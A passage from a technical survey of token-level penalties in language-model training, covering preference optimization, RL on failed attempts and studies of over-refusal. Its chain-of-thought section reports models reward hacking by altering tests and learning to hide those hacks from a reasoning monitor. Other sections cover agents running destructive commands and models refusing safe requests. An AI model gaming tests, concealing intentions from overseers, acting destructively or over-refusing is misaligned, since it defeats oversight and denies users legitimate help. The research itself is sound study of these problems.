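Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, address this problem with a score that can be positive or negative. They compute the gradient $g_t^-$ of each rejected token's log probability and compare it with the gradient $g^+$ of the preferred response. A positive inner product means that penalizing the token would also tend to lower the probability of the preferred response. The score $s_t$ is the larger of two inner products, one with the preferred response in the same pair and one with the average over all preferred responses. The weight is

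$$b_t=\sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_j|s_j|}\right)$$

This applies the idea of gradient entanglement to individual tokens. In the earlier example, the preferred response had a squared gradient norm of 4, its inner product with the rejected response was 5, and its log probability fell by $C$. Suppose the inner product of 5 is made up of +6 from one shared word and −1 from one harmful word. In a simplified version that uses only the gradient of the paired response, the shared word gets a weight of 0.27 and the harmful word gets 0.54. The inner product drops to about 1.1, and the log probability of the preferred response rises by $2.9C$.

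Dutulescu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 209,000 preference pairs. Across 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering, GAW-PO improved the average score by 0.97 points over DPO and 0.65 points over the best competing method. Its scores kept improving at low values of $\beta$, where DPO's fell sharply.

The formula keeps every weight between 0.27 and 0.73, so GAW-PO also weakens the penalty on the whole response. In the example above, a uniform weight of 0.5 alone would make the preferred response gain $1.5C$. The weaker penalty could therefore account for part of the stability at low $\beta$, and a run with uniform weights of 0.5 would be the right comparison.

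GAW-PO is less circular than TIS-DPO because it computes the weights before preference training, without a separately trained comparison model. But it still assumes that everything in the preferred response should be protected, so a flaw that appears in both responses would also be penalized less.

### Giving the lost probability a destination

Token weights determine which tokens lose probability, but not which tokens gain it. DPO specifies the replacement only at the first position where the responses differ, by shifting probability from the rejected token to the preferred one. Token-level contrast does the same at later positions by pairing each penalized token with a better alternative.

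The method grew out of unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2020 to stop models from repeating themselves. For an unwanted token with probability $p$, its loss is

$$L_{\text{UL}}=-\log(1-p)$$

The token's logit falls by $p$ for a step of size 1, so the penalty fades as the token becomes unlikely. But the loss doesn't specify a token to favor instead. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* that it also raises the probability of irrelevant tokens. Their loss contrasts the correct next token with recent tokens that the model might wrongly repeat, and leaves the logits of all other tokens alone.

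A bad response doesn't come with a correct token for each position. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, therefore let the model suggest one. At each position in a bad response, they sample an alternative from the model's most likely other tokens and minimize

$$L_{\text{CRINGE}}=\log\big(1+e^{\,z^--z^+}\big)$$

where $z^-$ is the logit of the bad response's token and $z^+$ that of the alternative. If their probabilities are $p$ and $q$, one logit falls by $p/(p+q)$ and the other rises by the same amount.

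In the earlier example with four tokens, an ordinary penalty on A, the most likely token, lowered its probability from 0.70 to 0.60 and raised B from 0.20 to 0.28. With B as the sampled alternative, CRINGE lowers A to 0.38 and raises B to 0.51. When it penalizes D, which has a probability of 0.01, and samples A as the alternative, the logits of A and D each move by only 0.014, which almost eliminates squeezing.

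But contrast alone does not protect benign tokens. The next table shows, again with invented probabilities, how far each loss lowers a token's logit in one step. The alternatives are "is" for "was" and "Paris" for "Kuwait".

| Token | Probability | Alternative | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | CRINGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| was | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Kuwait | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
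| Kuwait, later in training | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Unlikelihood and CRINGE stop lowering the probability of "Kuwait" once it is unlikely, but at first they penalize "was" much more strongly than gradient ascent does. Tuan and Wang give this strong penalty on likely words as one reason unlikelihood training easily breaks a model's language. CRINGE penalizes every token in a bad response, so it also needs good examples to raise the probability of words like "was" again. A trainer could instead use token weights to restrict the contrast to harmful words.

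Adolphs and colleagues tested CRINGE on a 400-million-parameter chat model that often answered toxic messages with toxic replies. The share of safe replies was 59.4% before this training, 86.7% after unlikelihood training and 94.5% after CRINGE. It reached 99.9% when the model also trained on its own labeled replies. The last figure is less convincing because the same classifier labeled those replies and judged the final results, though CRINGE also scored better on a different safety classifier. The overlap between the model's ordinary replies and human ones rose slightly, from 15.9 to 16.6.

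Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the model can produce reasonable alternatives. In a dangerous procedure, the most likely alternative to a harmful word may be its synonym, and contrasting the two would then move probability from one harmful answer to another.

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) extended the loss to preference pairs in *Some things are more CRINGE than others* and reported better results than DPO and PPO on the AlpacaFarm benchmark.

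### Which experiments measured harm to good text

Researchers can test directly whether a method protected benign tokens by comparing the log probability of those tokens in good responses before and after training. Higher benchmark scores are not enough, because they could come from stronger penalties on harmful tokens, larger rewards for preferred ones or a weaker penalty overall.

Liu and colleagues come closest among the main weighted DPO papers. When they trained on summaries, the reward for preferred responses fell under DPO and rose under TIS-DPO. But their TIS-DPO curve includes the token weights, so it could rise even if the responses became less likely. For example, if one token with a weight of 4 gains 1 in log probability and three tokens with a weight of 1 each lose 1, the weighted total rises by 1 while the response's actual log probability falls by 2. They also compared their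 weights with the words GPT-4 picked as important, but they asked it for words that made a response harmless, not for benign words in harmful responses.

In work on contrast, Jiang and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary text more directly, using perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Their loss function cut the share of repeated four-token sequences from 51% to 0.8%, and perplexity on 512-token passages rose only from 18.0 to 18.7. On 50-token passages, however, it rose from 26 to 64, an increase that testing only the longer passages would have missed.

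Tuan and Wang measured perplexity on the preferred responses. DPO widened the gap between good and bad responses the most but made the preferred ones harder for the model to predict. ExMATE, a loss whose penalty shrinks as the bad response becomes unlikely, improved both measures slightly. When ExMATE replaced ordinary supervised training before DPO, the resulting model won 56% of comparisons and lost 38%. These measurements cover whole preferred responses, so they still do not isolate the benign words.

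Such a measurement also requires deciding which words are benign, which can depend on the request. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to use hacked customer data for marketing without getting caught. The rejected answer recommends pseudonyms, encryption and firewalls, which would be good advice for a company protecting its customers. A trainer who penalizes those words should check that the model still recommends encryption when a legitimate company asks.

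## Penalizing failed attempts in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own bad examples. The checker usually checks only the final answer, and GRPO then gives every token in a failed attempt the same negative advantage. But a failed attempt can contain many correct steps, some of which also appear in successful attempts.

### How little of a failed attempt may be wrong

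The error in a failed attempt can be small. In the example from Deng and colleagues described earlier, the model counts eight odd primes below 30 instead of nine. It lists the primes correctly, but its list of odd numbers stops at 27, so it misses 29 when it compares the two lists.

The rest of the attempt follows correctly from that incomplete list. A successful attempt at the same question also lists the primes and the odd numbers, finds the overlap and counts it. Penalizing the failed attempt therefore discourages most of the method that leads to the right answer.

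The result can be the lazy likelihood displacement described earlier, in which right attempts lose probability or barely gain any. Formally, it occurs when a right attempt $y^+$ satisfies

$$\log\pi_{\text{after}}(y^+\mid x)<\log\pi_{\text{before}}(y^+\mid x)+\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is zero or a small positive number.

To predict which questions are most affected by penalizing failed attempts, researchers extended the similarity theory behind the CHES score from pairs to groups of attempts. For a DeepSeek model tested on 57 questions, the ten with the highest scores included five of the ten on which right attempts gained least. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, tested on 47 questions, they included six of the ten. Ten questions picked at random would have included about two. The score therefore does better than chance, but it misses about half of the worst cases.

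### How NTHR reduces the penalty

A trainer could drop the risky questions, but that would waste data. Deng and colleagues instead reduce the penalty on individual tokens, using a score called the negative token hidden reward (NTHR). The score estimates how much a penalty on one token of a wrong attempt would hurt the right attempts at the same question. For token $k'$ of wrong attempt $j$, it is

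$$s_{j,k'}=\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\alpha_{k,k'}\,\langle h^+_{i,k},\,h^-_{j,k'}\rangle$$

The sums run over every token $k$ of every correct attempt $i$. The vectors $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the two tokens, and $\alpha$ measures how similar the two prediction errors are. A high score means the token resembles many tokens in the correct attempts, both in context and in prediction error.

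To set a threshold $\tau$, the method then computes the same kind of score for each token in the right attempts, averages the scores within each attempt, and multiplies the lowest average by a constant $\beta$. With $\beta=1$, a token in a wrong attempt qualifies for protection if it supports the right attempts more than the average token in the least supportive right attempt does.

Finally, the method multiplies the advantage of each qualifying token by a factor $\eta$ below 1. All other tokens keep the full penalty.

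Suppose two of eight attempts are right. Each token in a wrong attempt then has an advantage of −0.58. The two right attempts have average scores of 6 and 4, so the threshold is 4. The table uses invented scores for the primes example and sets $\eta$ to 0.

| Token in the wrong attempt | Score | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage with NTHR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| prime | 9 | −0.58 | 0 |
| intersection | 7 | −0.58 | 0 |
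| the | 0.3 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| the bracket that ends the list after 27 | −2 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

"Prime" and "intersection" are among the high-scoring words in Deng and colleagues' analysis of this attempt. "The" keeps its full advantage but gets only a small push, because the model predicts it with confidence. Its low score also reflects an improvement over CHES, because NTHR keeps the true values of $\alpha$ instead of replacing them with 1.

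The main weakness of NTHR is that it protects content that resembles the right attempts, whether or not that content is correct. If a wrong attempt uses a valid method that none of the right attempts used, its good steps may get no protection. NTHR also needs at least one right attempt per question, but this doesn't matter in GRPO, because when every attempt in a group fails, the advantages are all zero and there is no update.

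Deng and colleagues tried the method in the single-update test described earlier. With $\eta=0$ and $\beta=1$, correct attempts gained more than under GRPO on every question. Exempting the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped only modestly. This evidence is more direct than that in most work on token weights because the test measures the effect on good responses and controls for the size of the penalty.

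### Removing the penalty or reducing it

Deng and colleagues then trained several Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems and averaged their scores on five tests. One run removed the negative gradients entirely.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | No negative gradients | NTHR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.10 | 41.14 | 39.84 | 41.94 |
| The same model, harder training problems | 19.10 | 37.80 | not tested | 39.60 |
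| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Ins | 9.46 | 11.72 | not tested | 12.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Ins | 23.06 | 26.96 | not tested | 28.48 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.36 | 33.88 | not tested | 36.30 |

In the first row, training without negative gradients did worse than GRPO, and training with a reduced penalty did better. Negative gradients therefore helped overall, even though they held back correct attempts on many questions.

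These differences are small, however, and two of the five tests have few problems. AIME 2024 has 30 and the AMC set has 40, so one more correct answer raises the five-test average by 0.67 points on AIME or 0.5 points on AMC. One extra AIME problem accounts for most of NTHR's 0.80-point lead in the first row. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the 2.42-point lead comes from five more AMC problems and one more AIME problem, while scores on two of the larger tests fell. Any single row is therefore weak evidence, though NTHR's lead in all five settings counts in its favor.

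### Learning only from failures or only from successes

A broader comparison supports training on both right and wrong attempts. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on only right attempts, only wrong attempts, or both. The runs with both used DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

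Qwen2.5-7B-Math improved when trained on only successful attempts or only failed ones, but it improved more with both. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason from a stronger model's examples, got worse with either kind alone and improved steadily only with both. It scored better on held-out problems after training on failures than after training on successes.

When Qwen3-8B-Base trained only on right attempts, it learned to guess answers without working through the problem. With only wrong attempts, its reward fluctuated without improving and its output eventually turned into garbled characters. Tang and colleagues explain that repeated penalties keep moving probability from likely tokens to others, including irrelevant ones. This matches the earlier four-token example, in which a penalty on the most likely token raised all the alternatives. When a model trains only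 on wrong attempts, no reward favors sensible alternatives over irrelevant ones.

These findings limit what we can conclude from Zhu and colleagues' result that Qwen3-4B did as well when trained only on its own failed attempts as when trained with GRPO. Tang and colleagues only partly reproduced the benefit. When they measured the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, training on failures alone matched DAPO for Qwen2.5-7B-Math but not for the other models.

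They also varied the balance between rewards and penalties on Qwen2.5-7B-Math, multiplying one or the other by factors from 0.2 to 5. Only the ratio seemed to matter, since doubling the rewards had much the same effect as halving the penalties. The best results on held-out problems came when penalties were twice as strong as rewards. Stronger rewards made the training score rise faster but narrowed the range of answers the model tried. For mathematics, then, a weaker penalty is not always better, and it is more useful to ask where the penalty should fall.

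### Penalizing likely or unlikely tokens

Tang and colleagues next changed the penalty on the 20% of tokens in wrong attempts that the model had rated most or least likely, multiplying their advantages by 0.2 or 5. A stronger penalty on likely tokens increased the model's entropy (the spread of its predictions), while a stronger penalty on unlikely tokens reduced it. The reduction is what we would expect from the squeezing effect, and it occurred in models that train on their own fresh attempts.

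Tang and colleagues' method, A3PO, therefore strengthens the penalty on likely tokens in wrong attempts and the reward for unlikely tokens in right ones. The extra factor is $\max(\rho-\alpha s,\,1)$, where $s$ is the training step. With $\rho=2$ and $\alpha=0.01$, for example, the penalty would start at double strength and return to normal after 100 steps. The extra weight has to fade because performance could collapse if it stayed on too long. They report gains across three models and five reasoning benchmarks.

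*TTPO* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does nearly the opposite and leaves the likely tokens alone. It trains a model on test problems without the answers by generating 64 attempts at each problem and treating the most common answer as correct. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the AIME 2026 competition, the most common answer was wrong about 85% of the time. Even then, about 79% of the attempts that disagreed with it were also wrong, so a penalty for disagreement was usually justified.

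TTPO applies GRPO's penalty only to the disagreeing attempts. For the agreeing ones, it trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen the majority answer. This removes the positive advantages that would normally offset penalties on correct steps, so Wang and colleagues add a token mask. They score each token by

$$s_t=-\log p_t\,(1-\hat H_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the token's probability and $\hat H_t$ is the entropy of the model's prediction, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 within the attempt. Training penalizes only the half of the tokens with the highest scores.

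One of the paper's examples is a geometry problem about a square, where the correct answer is 7. In the failed attempt, the model calls a side "vertical" although it is horizontal in the model's own coordinates, and gets $\sqrt{397}$. The table uses invented values to show how the score treats four kinds of token.

| Token | Probability | Scaled entropy | Score | Penalized? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
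| "6", copied from the question | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.01 | no |
| "vertical", a slip | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1.33 | yes |
| "so", one of many suitable words | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.19 | yes |
| a wrong formula that the model always uses | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | no |

The mask leaves the copied number alone and penalizes the slip, "vertical". Squeezing may even help, because penalizing "vertical" moves probability to the model's most likely word, which could well be "horizontal". But the mask also penalizes the harmless "so", since it always penalizes half of the tokens, however few are wrong. And it misses the wrong formula. Wang and colleagues describe their targets as confident errors, but a token scores highly only if the model gave it a low probability, so an error that the model makes habitually gets almost no penalty. A3PO would penalize the habitual error heavily, along with many correct steps that are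 just as likely.

The mask improved results on all three competitions in the ablation.

| Competition | With the mask | Without the mask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2026 | 46.5 | 45.4 |
| HMMT 2026 | 31.6 | 29.5 |
| BRUMO 2025 | 54.7 | 50.0 |

Masking half of the tokens also removes much of the penalty, and a run that masked a random half would have shown how much the choice of tokens contributed. Each score is the best of several checkpoints, which inflates the results for every method. Training covered only the first 1,024 tokens of each attempt, so later mistakes were not penalized.

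### Penalizing one faulty step

When the model acts as an agent, running commands and calling other software, the environment often shows which step failed. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two coding models, with 225.8 billion and 33.4 billion parameters, trained with a penalty limited to the failed step. If a tool call produces an error, every token in that step gets a reward of −0.05, but tokens in other steps do not. A malformed tool call gets a penalty of 0.1, applied only to the last turn. The only positive reward is 1, for passing the task's final test.

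This is one of the clearest cases of a developer replacing a whole-response penalty with a local one in large models. There is no comparison run, so the case shows that the method is practical but not that it improves the result. The label is also coarse, because a failed command can be a reasonable way to find out whether a file exists, and the penalty covers all the text of the step, including any sound reasoning that led to the call.

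An agent can avoid errors by making fewer tool calls. Poolside also deducts 0.1 when the model makes fewer than a minimum number of calls, and tuned this rule to prevent the model from stopping too early. Together with the reward for success, this penalty encourages the model to keep working.

### The inaction trap

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) studies this risk directly. It trains agents to obey rules that don't affect whether the task succeeds, such as checking a precondition before acting or not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Outcome rewards cannot teach such rules, and breaking them is sometimes the faster way to succeed. RLVP therefore adds a penalty on the tokens of each action that breaks a rule.

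When Li and Shi trained agents with the penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every run. Doing nothing breaks no rules, so it is the easiest way to avoid the penalty, a problem Li and Shi call the inaction trap.

Training can also reinforce inaction when an outcome reward exists but no attempt earns it. Suppose all four attempts at a task fail, two of them break a rule and get −1, and one of the other two did nothing. The outcome reward is the same for all four, so it doesn't affect their relative scores. The penalties have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives the attempts that broke the rule an advantage of −1 and the other two an advantage of +1. Training then makes inaction more likely. Once some attempts succeed, the outcome reward starts to lower the idle attempt's advantage.

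Li and Shi derive four design rules:

- Penalize a specific action that a program can check, never a lack of progress.
- Keep the reward for the outcome as the main signal.
- Give credit for the action that obeys the rule, as well as a penalty for the one that breaks it.
- Make sure that the model sometimes obeys the rule early in training, if necessary by showing it a few demonstrations, and choose actions whose credit is hard to earn by trickery.

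Penalties alone did not reliably produce agents that both succeeded and obeyed the rules, but the full method, which added the credit and the demonstrations, did so in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, a set of tasks solved by typing commands into a computer. The penalty applied to destructive commands, such as those that delete a database.

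| Measure | Outcome reward only | With the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Destructive actions per task | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per task | about 4 | about 13 |
| Share of tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |

The agent became less destructive without becoming passive. The difference in tasks solved is within the variation between runs, but both figures are very low. Li and Shi acknowledge they have not yet shown the same benefit in a capable model. They also had to write the rules by hand.

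### What carries over to safety training

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and agent tasks. The destructive commands in RLVP are the closest to a safety problem, and they suit a local penalty unusually well because a program can identify the offending action. Few harmful answers contain a single action that a program could identify. The inaction trap is also a greater concern in safety training, because refusals face no equivalent of a final test that a model can pass only by doing the task. A model that refuses everything avoids every penalty for unsafe answers, so only a reward for helping with safe requests would discourage blanket refusal.

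NTHR might also be less protective in safety training. In mathematics, right and wrong attempts share much of their reasoning. When the request is dangerous, the right attempts are refusals, which may have little in common with an unsafe answer beyond basic grammar. NTHR would then protect few tokens, even though the unsafe answer may contain a lot of harmless explanation that the model needs for other requests.

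### When the grader can read the reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text can reveal reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward through a shortcut, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that a second model could detect such hacking by OpenAI's o3-mini far better when it read o3-mini's reasoning than when it saw only o3-mini's actions and outputs.

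Baker and colleagues advise against strongly penalizing the plans that such a monitor finds in a model's reasoning, because this can teach the model to hide its intentions without ending the misbehavior.

A small training run at Google gave a similar result. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, describes a run in which training put pressure on the model's reasoning. The run was not part of any model that Google released. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures:

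| Measure | Change during training |
| --- | --- |
| Wording related to hacking in the reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the solution features track the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while openly mentioned hacks would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. On these assumptions, most of the change was a rise in silent hacks, and the steep fall in hacking-related wording, which could easily be mistaken for an improvement, means mainly that the model wrote less about what it was doing.

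In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in such wording in the first run. The comparison supports that conclusion, but it is weaker evidence that the pressure also caused the extra hacking, since reinforcement learning can teach shortcuts without that pressure.

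In Google's run, the grader could see the reasoning, so training directly rewarded the model for staying silent. This differs from the damage to benign tokens in the primes example, where correct steps lose probability as a side effect that benefits nobody. The next table shows how GRPO can reward this silence, using four invented attempts at a programming task. The grader reads the reasoning and gives 0 to any attempt that admits to a shortcut.

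| Attempt | Advantage if the grader reads the reasoning | Advantage if it sees only the solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest, passes the tests | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Honest, fails the tests | −1.00 | −1.73 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | −1.00 | +0.58 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | +1.00 | +0.58 |

If the grader reads the reasoning, it penalizes a shortcut that the reasoning admits but rewards a silent one as much as honest work. A more precise token mask would make this worse by concentrating the penalty on the sentence that admits the shortcut. Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes the advantage of staying silent, but both shortcuts are then rewarded. The trainer still has to fix the tests, and can use the honest reasoning to find which ones are faulty.

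Developers can also expose the reasoning to the reward function by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. Whether it did harm depends on if the reward function marked attempts down because of the content of their reasoning.

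Silent hacking can also have other causes. The UK's AI Security Institute trained open models in a programming environment with known loopholes and asked them not to use the loopholes. The models learned to use them anyway. In a run with a penalty for drifting from the reference model, the model's reasoning did not match its actions, while in a run without that penalty it did. Two runs are weak evidence, but the result is plausible. The reference model would rarely write a plan to cheat, so a drift penalty on the reasoning discourages the trained model from writing one down.

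### When a penalty on the output reaches the reasoning

Hiding the reasoning from the grader does not completely protect it from the penalty. GRPO gives the same advantage to every token in an attempt, including the reasoning, even if the grader read only the final output. If a grader penalizes any output that contains a customer's address, attempts that mention the address in the reasoning will fail more often, because the output will often contain it too. Training then makes the mention in the reasoning less likely. Training on the output may also change the reasoning because the same parameters produce both. Researchers have seen models learn to obscure their reasoning when only the output was supervised, and this can extend to tasks outside the training data.

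This is closer to the spillover onto benign tokens, and a token mask can address part of it. The trainer can apply the reward for solving the task to all tokens, but apply the penalty for bad output only to the output:

$$A_t=\begin{cases}A^{\text{task}} & \text{if token } t \text{ is in the reasoning}\\ A^{\text{task}}+A^{\text{penalty}} & \text{if token } t \text{ is in the output}\end{cases}$$

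Here the two advantages come from separate grades. The mask removes the direct pressure on the reasoning, but a habit learned in the output can still spread to the reasoning because the same parameters produce both. Using one model for the reasoning and another for the output would prevent this, but would require training and running both. With either approach, the penalty no longer discourages reasoning that leads to bad outputs, so the model may keep planning them and must learn not to follow those plans when it writes the output.

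## Finding out whether over-refusal comes from the penalty

Over-refusal could come from penalties on harmful answers or from training on examples of refusals. A token mask can limit a penalty to certain tokens, but it cannot help if the model learned to over-refuse by imitating refusals.

### Tests for over-refusal

*XSTest* contains 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types. One type uses words with a second, unsafe meaning, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Other types cover violence in video games, historical events or the private details of fictional characters. A model that answers everything would get a perfect score on these prompts, so the test also includes 200 unsafe prompts, most of them small edits of the safe ones. For example, "Kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person".

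People labeled the original responses by hand as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, where the model objects but also answers. A Llama 2 chat model with 70 billion parameters fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. Without its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), the model fully refused 14% and partially refused 15.6%. Anyone comparing training methods therefore has to keep the system prompt fixed.

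OR-Bench is a newer and larger test, with 80,000 automatically generated prompts in ten categories. Researchers mostly use its hard subset of 1,319 prompts, which even strong models often refuse. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the classic over-refusal tests as close to saturated for six recent models, which leaves little room for improvement. But over-refusal persists in newer kinds of model. On *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that process audio, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of the harmless queries and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%.

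### Refusal training with and without a penalty

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, ran a comparison that nearly isolates the effect of the penalty. They started from two chat models that already refused many unsafe requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-It. Their data contained 400 unsafe requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and 400 ordinary instructions as a retain set.

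Their method, DOOR (dual-objective optimization for refusal), adds an NPO penalty to supervised refusal training:

$$L_{\text{DOOR}}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y^s\mid x,\,y^h_{<k})\big]+L_{\text{NPO}}(y^h)$$

Here $y^s$ is the refusal, $y^h$ is the harmful answer, and $y^h_{<k}$ is the opening of that answer, cut off at a random point. The first term trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer, which protects against prefilling attacks. The second term penalizes the whole harmful answer, with the fading weight described earlier. Unlike in DPO, the reward for the refusal keeps its full strength as the gap between the likelihoods of the two responses widens.

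A second version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most in a refusal. The weight of token $t$ is

$$w_t=\left(\frac{\pi^*(y^s_t\mid x,\,y^s_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^s_t\mid x,\,y^s_{<t})}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

where $\pi^*$ is a model already trained for safety, in practice with DPO, and $\tau$ is 5. If that model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.64 and the reference model gives it 0.02, the ratio is 32 and the weight is 2. A word that both models find equally likely has a weight of 1.

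The supervised baseline also trains on refusals that follow harmful openings but has no NPO term, so it serves as the run without a penalty. HellaSwag tests common sense by having a model choose the best continuation of a passage.

| Method | XSTest refusals, Llama-3-8B | XSTest refusals, Gemma-2-2B | HellaSwag, Llama-3-8B | HellaSwag, Gemma-2-2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.409 | 0.422 | 0.577 | 0.536 |
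| Supervised | 0.396 | 0.400 | 0.564 | 0.513 |
| DPO | 0.456 | 0.438 | 0.564 | 0.478 |
| DOOR | 0.407 | 0.407 | 0.565 | 0.504 |
| W-DOOR | 0.440 | 0.440 | 0.573 | 0.507 |

At face value, these results suggest that the penalty is not the main cause of over-refusal. DOOR penalizes whole harmful answers, yet the model trained with it refused slightly less often than the original model. The refusal rate rose with W-DOOR, which puts extra weight on words in the refusals. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this weight was too heavy. When the random cut comes early, the opening of a harmful answer can be harmless, so the model may also learn to switch to a refusal after harmless text.

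DPO had the highest refusal rate on Llama and the largest loss of capability on Gemma. It also made refusals after a harmful opening less likely than in the original model. But DPO and DOOR differ in how they reward refusals as well as in how they penalize harmful answers, so the comparison does not show which difference caused these results.

The table is weak evidence about over-refusal because its refusal rates may combine safe and unsafe prompts, with no separate counts for each. The paper's appendix describes 350 safe XSTest queries, but XSTest has only 250. A rate based on 250 prompts must be a multiple of 0.004, and 0.409 is not. All ten rates in the table match a whole number of refusals out of 450, the total number of safe and unsafe prompts. If the rates cover all 450, a model that refused only the 200 unsafe prompts would score 0.444. On Llama, W-DOOR would then have refused 198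 prompts and DOOR 183, and the 15 extra refusals could all be correct. DPO would have refused 205, at least five of them wrongly.

Even with clean counts, the design would leave several questions open:

- No run masked the penalty, so the results cannot show whether benign tokens in the harmful answers played a part.
- The starting models had already been through safety training, and some of their over-refusal may date from then.
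- The published formula for W-DOOR applies the NPO penalty token by token, so its penalty may differ from DOOR's as well.
- W-DOOR takes its weights from a DPO model, which could pass on that model's own tendency to over-refuse.

A more recent comparison also gives no evidence that the penalty causes over-refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse harmful requests. One of their methods was ORPO, which combines supervised training on the preferred response with a term that lowers the likelihood of the rejected response relative to the preferred one. The table gives the share of safe XSTest prompts that each model refused.

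| Model | Before training | Supervised | Supervised with reasoning | ORPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

ORPO penalizes rejected answers, but all three models over-refused less after ORPO than after plain supervised training. The difference on Gemma is within the margin of error. The ORPO models also complied with fewer harmful requests. The supervised runs used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts with paired answers, so the data could explain the difference.

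The models in the column for supervised training with reasoning learned to explain why a request was safe or harmful before they responded. Neither supervised method includes a penalty, yet over-refusal on Gemma was 36.0% with one and 0.8% with the other, so the kind of positive example can make a large difference to over-refusal.

### Refusal triggers

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for over-refusal that involves no penalty. A request for help making a fake testimonial video contains harmless phrases, such as "Can you help me" and "create a video". A model that learns to refuse the whole request may also learn to associate these phrases, which the paper calls refusal triggers, with refusal.

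To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training request and keep everything else. They then trained an "uncensored" Llama-3-8B, which seldom refused anything, by imitation alone, with refusals given 20% of the weight in the loss and ordinary answers 80%. The model refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests before training and 71.4% after. As the explanation predicts, the rate after training was lower, at 45.4%, for loose rewordings that dropped some of the original details.

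If triggers cause over-refusal, training on helpful answers to safe requests that contain the same triggers should reduce it most. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The table shows how often the uncensored Llama model refused each kind of safe request.

| Safe requests | Before training | Trained with Alpaca | Trained with matched examples |
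| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| General dialogue | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |

So imitating refusals can cause severe over-refusal without any negative gradient. The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal, but it remained well above its starting level. They also made the model slightly less safe. It failed to refuse 8.0% of unsafe SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 1.4% with Alpaca.

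Triggers probably do not explain all of this. School mathematics problems have little in common with harmful requests, so refusing 96% of them looks more like a general tendency to refuse. The severity also depends on the setup. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* tested milder refusal training, mixing 1,000 refusals with 20,000 Alpaca examples. The refusal rate on safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones rose above 20%, but the models still answered most of these prompts.

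### How refusals spread between similar prompts

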